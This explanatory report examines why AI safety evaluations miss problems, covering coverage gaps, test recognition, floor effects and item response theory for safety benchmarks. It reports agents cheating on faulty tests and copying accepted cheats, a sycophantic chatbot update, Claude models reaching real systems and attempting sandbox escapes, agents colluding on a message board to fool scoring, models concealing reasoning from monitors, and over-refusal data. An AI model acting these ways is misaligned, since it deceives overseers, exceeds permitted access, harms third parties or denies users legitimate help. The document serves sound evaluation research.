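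The researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It then looked well behaved in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes actions over many steps. The best-supported explanation is that the chat tests did not cover the remaining misbehaviour. More varied safety training reduced the problem, which fits this explanation. Harder chat questions might not have revealed the misbehaviour.

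In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed a model's surroundings while keeping the model and the type of task the same. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six commercial models, and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. The score is the share of agents that cheated to pass the faulty test, so lower is safer.

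When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents running the same model worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nearly every agent cheated on the same kind of task in a team, so the low rate for agents working alone does not mean that the task made cheating too difficult or unattractive to observe. The change in surroundings caused the difference, and Vaid's later experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to treat the accepted label as permission,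 and the code itself shows them a method that works.

Some agents cheated without seeing an example of cheating. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they were in a team with an empty record and were not told this.

One of the experiments also shows how a test in one setting can mislead someone choosing between models. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents per model at each level:

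| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 17% | 44% |
| One | 86% | 58% | 96% |
| Three | 94% | 68% | 100% |

With no teammate's cheat in view, GPT-4.1 looked slightly safer than Terra, although the gap could easily be chance. With one cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated far more often than Terra, by 28 points, or about four standard errors. The models differed in how they responded to a teammate's cheat, which the condition with no cheat in view could not show. Luna's cheating rate was so close to 100% after one cheat that the experiment could hardly measure the effect of two more.

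Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is good evidence about this situation, but Vaid cites another team's experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. How the models rank may depend on the setting.

The 94% figure is not an estimate for real teams of agents, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The effect did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

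### A chatbot update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, as quoted by lennxa, reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had tested the update mainly through offline evaluations, which are done before release without real users, and an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, with a small number of users. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the users seemed to like the model. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that the company released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt "slightly off".

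OpenAI concluded that its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The best-supported cause is therefore missing coverage, which harder questions about facts or programming would not have fixed. OpenAI's explanation gives no evidence of a ceiling effect.

The user trial had a different weakness. People often enjoy agreement and praise, so a sycophantic model may do at least as well in one as an honest model. In that case, a good result is not evidence against sycophancy, no matter how many people take part.

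OpenAI believes that its training changes, which included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company thus used people's immediate approval both to train the model and to judge the result. Only the expert testers noticed something wrong, and OpenAI said it should have paid more attention to them.

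### Models that entered real systems during tests

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, but judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be low.

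On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

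Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September and added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models: an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. In July, the company had described the events as closer to operational failures, but it now found two forms of misalignment: reckless pursuit of the task and biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real. It considered the behaviour more severe than anything in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of failure.

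#### Why the audit gave no warning

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an automated audit in which a Claude model sets up situations that might provoke bad behaviour. A grader scores the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results for Mythos Preview, reports scores of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse.

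Those scores are close to the floor, so the audit had little room to show that a later model was better. But it had plenty of room to show that a model was worse, so a floor effect doesn't explain why Mythos 5 looked similar to Opus 4.8. Averaging may have hidden rare failures. If a model scored 10 instead of 1 in one conversation out of 100, its average would rise by only 0.09.

Anthropic's explanation is that the audit did not cover the relevant conditions. The company had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The runs in the incidents were also long, at about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic is now adding impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns and situations with several agents.

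All four incidents happened in a different kind of test, the cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before release to measure capability. The early version of Opus 4.6 entered another party's systems in January, but Anthropic did not find the incident until August. Evidence of bad behaviour can therefore go unnoticed in the transcripts of a capability test if nobody is looking for it.

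#### What later tests found

Anthropic then built new simulated scenarios, where a lower rate is again safer. In the first, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise was outside the permitted scope. In the second, the model could not finish an ordinary programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in. The third was a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

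| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had seemed roughly comparable in June, but they differed by 43 points, or about two logits, in the first scenario. This is strong evidence that the earlier tests missed an important difference. The size of the gap is less certain. Anthropic designed the scenario to reproduce behaviour from the incidents, including the one involving Mythos 5, and a test built around one model's failures tends to show that model at its worst.

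Other results make Mythos 5 look less exceptional. Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape the sandbox in 70% of runs, more often than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most willing to do so in its summary. On a test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.0 and Opus 4.8 about 4.6, which is slightly worse.

The order of the models also changes between scenarios. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in its automated audit. Sonnet 5 then took severely harmful actions less often than Opus 5 in the first scenario but tried to escape more often in the second. Anthropic warns against using these results for fine-grained rankings, partly because they depend on how the automated auditor sets up each situation.

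The Hugging Face column shows a clear floor effect. Eight released models, including three not in the table, never carried out the attack, although their rates in the first scenario ranged from 12% to 82%. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the scenario can detect a model that is willing to attack, but it cannot distinguish the released models from one another. The prompt said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count as a solution, which may have made the right choice easier to see.

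#### A difference dismissed as noise

Anthropic also compared two versions of Mythos 5 before release. It trained one on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. It trained the other without those exercises and with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

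The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it on a broader set of these exercises. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is evidence that the exercises help, but the copy differed from the rejected version, so nobody knows whether that version would have avoided the incident.

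Neither version was at the limit of the scale, but the tests were too noisy to separate the two and did not focus on the behaviour that later mattered. The difference between the versions was within normal variation, which was only weak evidence that they were equally safe. At the time, Anthropic also had very little evidence that the exercises would help, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier.

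#### Many agents with a shared message board

The attack that Anthropic simulated had taken place in July 2026. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let one staff member from Redwood Research and two from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spend six days at its offices. They mainly studied the period from 7 to 13 July.

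*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheats.

A test of a single agent could not have shown this kind of cooperation, so changed surroundings are a plausible cause. Vaid's experiments support this by showing that exposure to other agents' work can spread cheating. But the investigation reconstructed only one episode, so it can't show how the same agents would have behaved without the board. Anthropic's simulation also had a message board with notes from other agents, and none of Anthropic's released models joined in, so the model's training probably mattered too.

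OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation based on the incident. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test separates those two models, but it cannot show whether a later model is safer than Astra in this respect, because Astra's rate is already zero.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident with Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Mythos 5 could therefore behave this way without the configuration error that preceded Anthropic's own incidents.

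### Two models that tied on a capability index

A similar problem occurs in tests of capability rather than safety. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Kelly Hong tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the study met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

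Ceiling effects may have contributed to the tie on the index. The previous version of Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI says the model has reached the limit of what those tests can measure.

But two models can also get similar overall scores because they have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the models' previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record in mathematics.

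The better-supported explanation for the 17-point gap is that the benchmarks leave out some kinds of work. Epoch's work tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and they require a model to gather context and use tools. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks tend to include only work that is easy to grade.

The gap between the two companies' models varies by version. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on the same kind of test, averaging 65%. A month later, GPT-6.2 Astra got about the same score, while Fable 5.2 scored well above it.

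### Separating a floor effect from test recognition

If a model misbehaves in 0% of trials, the situation may be too easy, giving even a model with some tendency to misbehave no reason to do so. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. To separate these explanations, testers can add pressure or temptation while keeping the situation equally realistic, or increase the realism alone.

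The invented misbehaviour rates below show what they might find:

| Reason for the original 0% | Original test | More pressure only | More realism only | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little pressure | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Test recognition | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The last row shows why testers need all four versions. If both problems are present, fixing only one leaves the score at zero, and the testers could wrongly reject both explanations. If all four versions give 0%, the model may really behave well in this kind of situation, or the test may still lack whatever would trigger the behaviour.

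The same design works for a ceiling effect on a test that counts harmless answers. It also works when a model behaves worse because it recognises the test. In that case, adding realism should lower the misbehaviour rate, so the rate on the original test must be above zero for a drop to be possible.

Testers can measure the effect of realism better from a starting point in the middle of the scale, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the floor and they could easily miss an effect there.

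#### Experiments that changed realism

In experiments described in Anthropic's September assessment, researchers changed how realistic a situation was without changing the task. They restarted Mythos 5 from two points in the incident transcript and edited the evidence it saw. At one of those points, with evidence that the target was real, the model wrote that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs.

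This is quite informative because 45% is far from both 0% and 100%, so a change of one logit would have moved the rate to 69% or 23%. Moderate evidence that the target was real seems to have had little effect on the model's behaviour.

Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

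Opus 4.7 responded more to statements about permission than to evidence that the company was real. When researchers restarted the model from its transcript, it acted against the real company's system in about 69% of runs. The rate was 67% after they added a record showing that the company had existed for years, but it fell to 23% when they added a notice that access was not permitted. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had already recognised that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that the exercise authorised an attack.

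These experiments began midway through a run, after the model had committed to a course of action. Timing matters because Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The edits might have had a larger effect at the beginning of a run. The experiments also did not vary how much pressure the task put on the model, so they cover only half of the design in the table.

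A simpler experiment is to add or remove an explicit sign of testing, as peralice did with the line about a benchmark. The task stayed the same, so a change in difficulty cannot explain why Fable 5.2 took the illicit shortcut less often with the line present. However, the line also described the benchmark as being about agent behaviour, which may have reminded the model to be careful.

#### Recognition can make behaviour worse

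In the blackmail scenario, recognition seemed to make Sonnet 4.5 behave better, but Anthropic's new capture-the-flag scenario suggests that it can also make models behave worse. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had said that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model seemed to treat everything as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors.

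A more realistic version of this test might therefore produce less misbehaviour. But what a model writes is weak evidence about why it acted. A model that would misbehave anyway to finish a task may write that the situation is fake as an excuse, and in these tests the situation was in fact fake. Only an experiment that varies realism separately can show whether the model misbehaved because it judged the situation to be fake.

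Anthropic found a sign of such excuse-making in Mythos 5's incident. When separate copies of the model saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only 1% as evidence that it was on the real internet.

Making a scenario more tempting often makes it look more contrived. Testers could use the method with separate copies to check for this, by asking fresh copies of a model to rate the realism of the easy and hard versions. Similar ratings would suggest that the versions differ only in difficulty. However, the gap between 79% and 1% suggests that a model may judge the same evidence differently in the middle of a task.

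#### Why written reasoning is becoming less useful

Testers often look for signs that a model recognizes a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers. On 2 December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

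*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

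A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down could also recognise a test without saying so. A transcript that doesn't mention testing is therefore becoming weaker evidence that recognition did not affect the result. Experiments that change the situation and measure the model's behaviour have an advantage because they do not rely on the model's explanation.

The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. A company may also monitor a model during real work, so testers would have to vary monitoring and testing separately to learn which one matters. Vaid's results are a reason to vary whether other agents are present too, because a model can take a realistic and suitably difficult test alone and still behave differently in a team.

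### Cases known because something went wrong

These cases cannot show how often safety tests fail to give a warning. OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update because it had gone wrong, and Anthropic studied Mythos 5 closely because of an incident. People are unlikely to write a report about two models that test alike and then behave alike for a year.

The number of incidents does not give a useful failure rate either. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs from incidents this severe, or one in 69 million. But the search included many kinds of training and testing, and most of those runs probably gave the model neither an impossible task nor an open internet connection. When researchers recreated the situation Opus 4.7 had faced, the model acted against the real target in more than two-thirds of runs. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do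 this in ordinary use.

Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained the fourth incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. That would give a better count of failures but would not show how many models tested well and then behaved well.

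To estimate how often tests miss differences that appear later, developers would have to choose which models to compare before knowing how they behave after testing. They could list every pair of models that a test failed to distinguish, monitor both models in similar work for a fixed period, and report how many pairs behaved differently.

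## Item response theory applied to safety benchmarks

A refusal rate counts every failure equally, whether nearly all models handle the prompt safely or most fail on it. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the properties of each item as well as each model's latent trait. Researchers use it to test models with far fewer prompts, and some also use it to separate models whose raw scores cluster near the ceiling. The evidence is much better for the first use than for the second.

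Item response theory comes from educational testing. *Module 16 Comparison of CTT and IRT* (2025) traces its logistic models to Allan Birnbaum's technical reports of 1957 and 1958 and Georg Rasch's 1960 book. Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems* (1980) is a book-length treatment of the theory that papers on AI evaluation still cite.

### The two-parameter model

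The two-parameter model adds each item's discrimination, a, to the earlier curve for the chance of passing:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance is still 50% when θ equals b. When θ is one unit above b, the chance is 62% if a is 0.5, 73% if a is 1 (as in the earlier one-logit example) and 88% if a is 2.

Safety researchers usually code a safe response as a pass, so a higher θ means a safer model by that benchmark's standard. They record the passes and failures of many models on many items in a table, and software finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit it. The table doesn't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale, so researchers typically assume that θ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. An item's difficulty is therefore relative to the models in the table.

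### Item information

Item information measures how much one response narrows the estimate of θ:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information an item gives about a model's latent trait θ is highest when the model has an even chance of passing, and falls towards zero as that chance approaches 0 or 1. If responses are independent once θ is known, the information from separate items adds up. The standard error of the estimate of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

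On a test of 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, a model at θ = 0 passes each item 50% of the time. Each item contributes 0.25 to the test information, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.20. A model at θ = 4 passes each item 98.2% of the time, so each item contributes only 0.018 and the standard error rises to about 0.75. It would take about 1,400 such items to measure the second model as precisely as 100 items measure the first.

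| Standard error with 100 items | Model at θ = 0 | Model at θ = 2 | Model at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.73 |
| a = 1, b = 4 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Items with higher discrimination improve ability estimates only for models whose ability is near the items' difficulty. Doubling the discrimination halves the error in the estimate at θ = 0 but more than triples it at θ = 4, where the model almost never fails. Matching the items' difficulty to the model's ability restores the original precision.

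One test can thus be precise for some models and nearly useless for others. For this reason, Samejima argued in *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing* that testers should judge a test mainly by the standard error of each estimate, not by a single reliability figure for the whole test.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item in the light of the answers so far. It runs as a loop:

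1. Start with a guess for θ, usually 0.
2. Give the model the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Score the response and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose every item has a = 1 and the prior for the trait is a normal distribution centered on 0. If the model passes a first item with difficulty b = 0, the estimate rises to 0.40, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.40. A second pass raises the estimate to 0.74. If the model then fails an item at 0.74, the estimate falls to 0.45. The steps shrink as evidence builds up, and the test settles on items that the model passes about half the time.

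Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to capability tests in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated item parameters from 102 language models, then used six benchmarks to track six other models during training. With 10 items per benchmark, the adaptive test predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an average error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for the raw score on 10 random items.

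The method also avoided mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01. A mislabelled question tends to have low discrimination, because better models are no more likely to give the answer marked correct, and the method rarely picks questions with low discrimination.

Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once its standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models. With this rule, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

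### Savings on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the adaptive method to safety tests. They ranked ten models that they had not used to estimate the item parameters, once from a small set of items and once from raw scores on the whole benchmark. They measured agreement between the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Adaptive items needed for agreement of 0.90 | Agreement with as many random items |
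|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.86 |

The adaptive method saved between 80% (SimpleSafetyTests) and 99.9% (AIR-Bench) of the items on the benchmarks other than HarmBench and SafetyBench. (Spagliardi and colleagues' ICML abstract gives 99.7% for AIR-Bench.) Random items did just as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where they reached 0.90 with about 556 items while the adaptive method stayed at 0.82 with 3,000.

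Much of the reduction in test items comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, not from IRT. On AIR-Bench, 38 random items gave an agreement of 0.93, a 99.3% reduction without the adaptive method. The adaptive method needs 6 items instead of a few dozen. That difference may not matter much to a developer running automated tests, but it could matter a lot if experts have to grade every answer.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection will help when discrimination varies widely between items, because a few items then carry most of the information and the loop can select them. But the method also helped on SimpleSafetyTests, where discrimination varied least. They recommend a fixed subset for developers who want every model to answer the same prompts, and their best fixed subsets saved 80% to 99.8%.

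These savings do not include the work of estimating the item parameters, which requires complete results from dozens of models. The method is worthwhile when testers will use a benchmark many times. For a single evaluation, running the whole benchmark is simpler and needs fewer assumptions.

### Whether IRT separates models at the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues also say that trait estimates distinguish models that cluster at the ceiling. Their main example is the earlier one from Anthropic Red Team, where θ estimates for the 67 models above 95% ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Estimates also varied widely among the 19 models that scored 95% or more on HarmBench. No model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench.

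A logistic scale stretches the gaps between scores near 0 or 1, so a wide spread in θ does not show that the method has found new differences. Converting raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 to log-odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8 logits, without using any information about individual items. The reported gap in θ was nearly five. The units are not quite the same, but the conversion alone accounts for most of the apparent resolution.

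The order of the models hardly changes either, with a rank correlation between θ and the raw score of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The item response model makes this likely. When all models answer the same items, the only feature of a model's responses that affects its estimate is the sum of the discriminations of the items it passed. The difficulty of the items it failed has no effect. Two models with the same number of failures get different estimates only if they failed items with different discriminations.

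That weighting can add information, for example by giving less weight to prompts that the grader scores erratically. But it added little in these safety tests. On AIR-Bench, trait estimates and raw scores ranked the models about equally well when items were chosen at random.

The standard errors are more useful than the spread. If every item has a = 1, the total information for a model expected to fail one of 1,000 prompts is at most about 1, so its standard error is at least 1.0. For a model expected to fail 43 of them, the standard error can be as low as 0.16. A gap of four or five units between those two models is clearly real, though their raw counts already showed this.

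Models with similar failure rates are harder to tell apart. Suppose one model fails a single prompt and another fails five. The logit gap is 1.6, but its standard error is about 1.1. If the failures don't overlap, two equally safe models would split the six failures at least this unevenly 22% of the time. Raising the discrimination of every item would not help, because it would shrink the gap and the standard error by the same factor.

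If a model passes every item, the estimate of θ based on its responses alone is infinite. Assuming that traits follow a normal distribution is what makes the estimate finite. In the example with 100 items at b = 0, scores of 98, 99 and 100 give estimates of 2.95, 3.14 and 3.36, each with a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5. Any model that passes all 100 items gets 3.36, whether its true trait is 4 or 10. That figure is closer to a lower limit than a measurement, but it looks like a measurement if it is reported without its standard error.

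Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items with almost no variation before choosing their fixed subsets, because items that every model passes do not help distinguish between models. Hofmann and colleagues point out a similar problem with items that no model passed during calibration. These all get the same maximum difficulty, so a new and better model soon reaches a group of items that the method cannot rank.

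The agreement measure can't show whether θ ranks models near the ceiling better than the raw score does, because it treats the raw score as correct. If θ did put two of these models in a better order, the measure would count that as an error. To test whether θ ranks them better, researchers would need an independent measure of safety, such as the models' behaviour on harder prompts.

Adaptive selection helps when a benchmark still has items that the best models sometimes fail. Hofmann and colleagues followed OLMo2-7B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Late in training, the model's raw score on 500 random items stopped rising consistently, but its trait estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept improving. Over the whole run, the correlation between training time and measured performance was 0.99 with the adaptive test and 0.91 without it. The adaptive test worked by selecting the hard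 items that remained, so a benchmark with none left needs new ones.

### Three traits in eight benchmarks

Using a single θ means assuming that one trait explains the responses. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They collected responses from 192 language models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks, fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, and looked for factors common to the resulting traits. On most of the benchmarks, a model passed an item by refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard it passed by answering a harmless request, and on TruthfulQA by answering truthfully.

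One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues label the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Their statistical criteria give conflicting results on the third factor, and the researchers consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

The third factor may partly result from how responses were graded. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, the only two benchmarks that the researchers scored by searching for set phrases. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, so one would expect it to fall under the same factor as HarmBench, which a language model graded.

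The refusal factor has two tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, a test of harmless requests, at the other. Traits on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

An average of all three scores therefore cancels much of what they measure. With 25 adaptive items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the ranking on that average with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The new average is coherent, but it measures a model's strictness rather than its safety or usefulness.

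Adaptive testing worked well on single benchmarks. With about ten items, 97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmarks, it estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items did. The advantage shrank as the tests grew longer, and with 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. The earlier study found no gain on HarmBench. The results may differ because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more models and measured errors in the score instead of the ranking.

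### Over-refusal as the price of a top refusal score

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark behind OR-Bench-Hard, which was built by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded risky. Across the 32 models tested, refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones had a rank correlation of 0.89. Claude models of the time refused the most prompts of both kinds.

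Tests of over-refusal can also saturate. XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, had become too easy for models such as Llama 3 70B, which answered nearly all of them properly. Cui and colleagues later made their hard set from prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. This selection left room to compare models, but it also makes refusal rates on the set a poor estimate of how often a model refuses ordinary harmless requests.

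A newer study seems to contradict the trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). Their results on OR-Bench include models with nearly every combination of the two. Lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
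|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

A floor effect probably weakened the correlation. Several models almost never gave an unsafe answer, so their harmful-compliance rates had little room to vary. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate was 0.16%, but *OPIUM* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned version complied with 32.5% of direct harmful requests from HarmBench. The graders differed, but the gap suggests that many of the prompts behind the 0.16% figure were too easy to show how the model responds to harder ones.

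The studies also measure different things. Al Hasan and Biswas treat a harmless answer to a harmful prompt as safe, so a model can do well on their measure without refusing. Comparing models mixes the effect of strictness with differences in how well the models recognise harm. Airavata refused harmless prompts more often than any other model and still gave many unsafe answers, which suggests it recognises harm poorly.

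Varying the strictness of a single model isolates the trade-off better. *OPIUM* describes an experiment that strengthened a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless requests also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of similar changes across the full range of strengths. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The gap between them was widest at moderate strengths and closed at high ones, where the model refused nearly everything.

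Reducing harmful compliance does not always increase over-refusal, though. The technique that gives *OPIUM* its name cut harmful compliance to 27.5% and raised full answers to harmless requests to 61.3%, both slight improvements. Cui and colleagues likewise found that newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors.

A high θ on a test of only harmful requests could come from good judgement or from strictness. This matters most near the ceiling, where a developer may have to make the model more cautious with everything to remove the last few failures. Reporting the over-refusal rate next to the refusal rate shows this added caution, provided the harmless prompts are hard enough that an overcautious model refuses some of them.

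### Propensities with a best range

The two-parameter curve always rises, so it suits traits where more is better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the curve does not suit propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in particular ways, because too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little.

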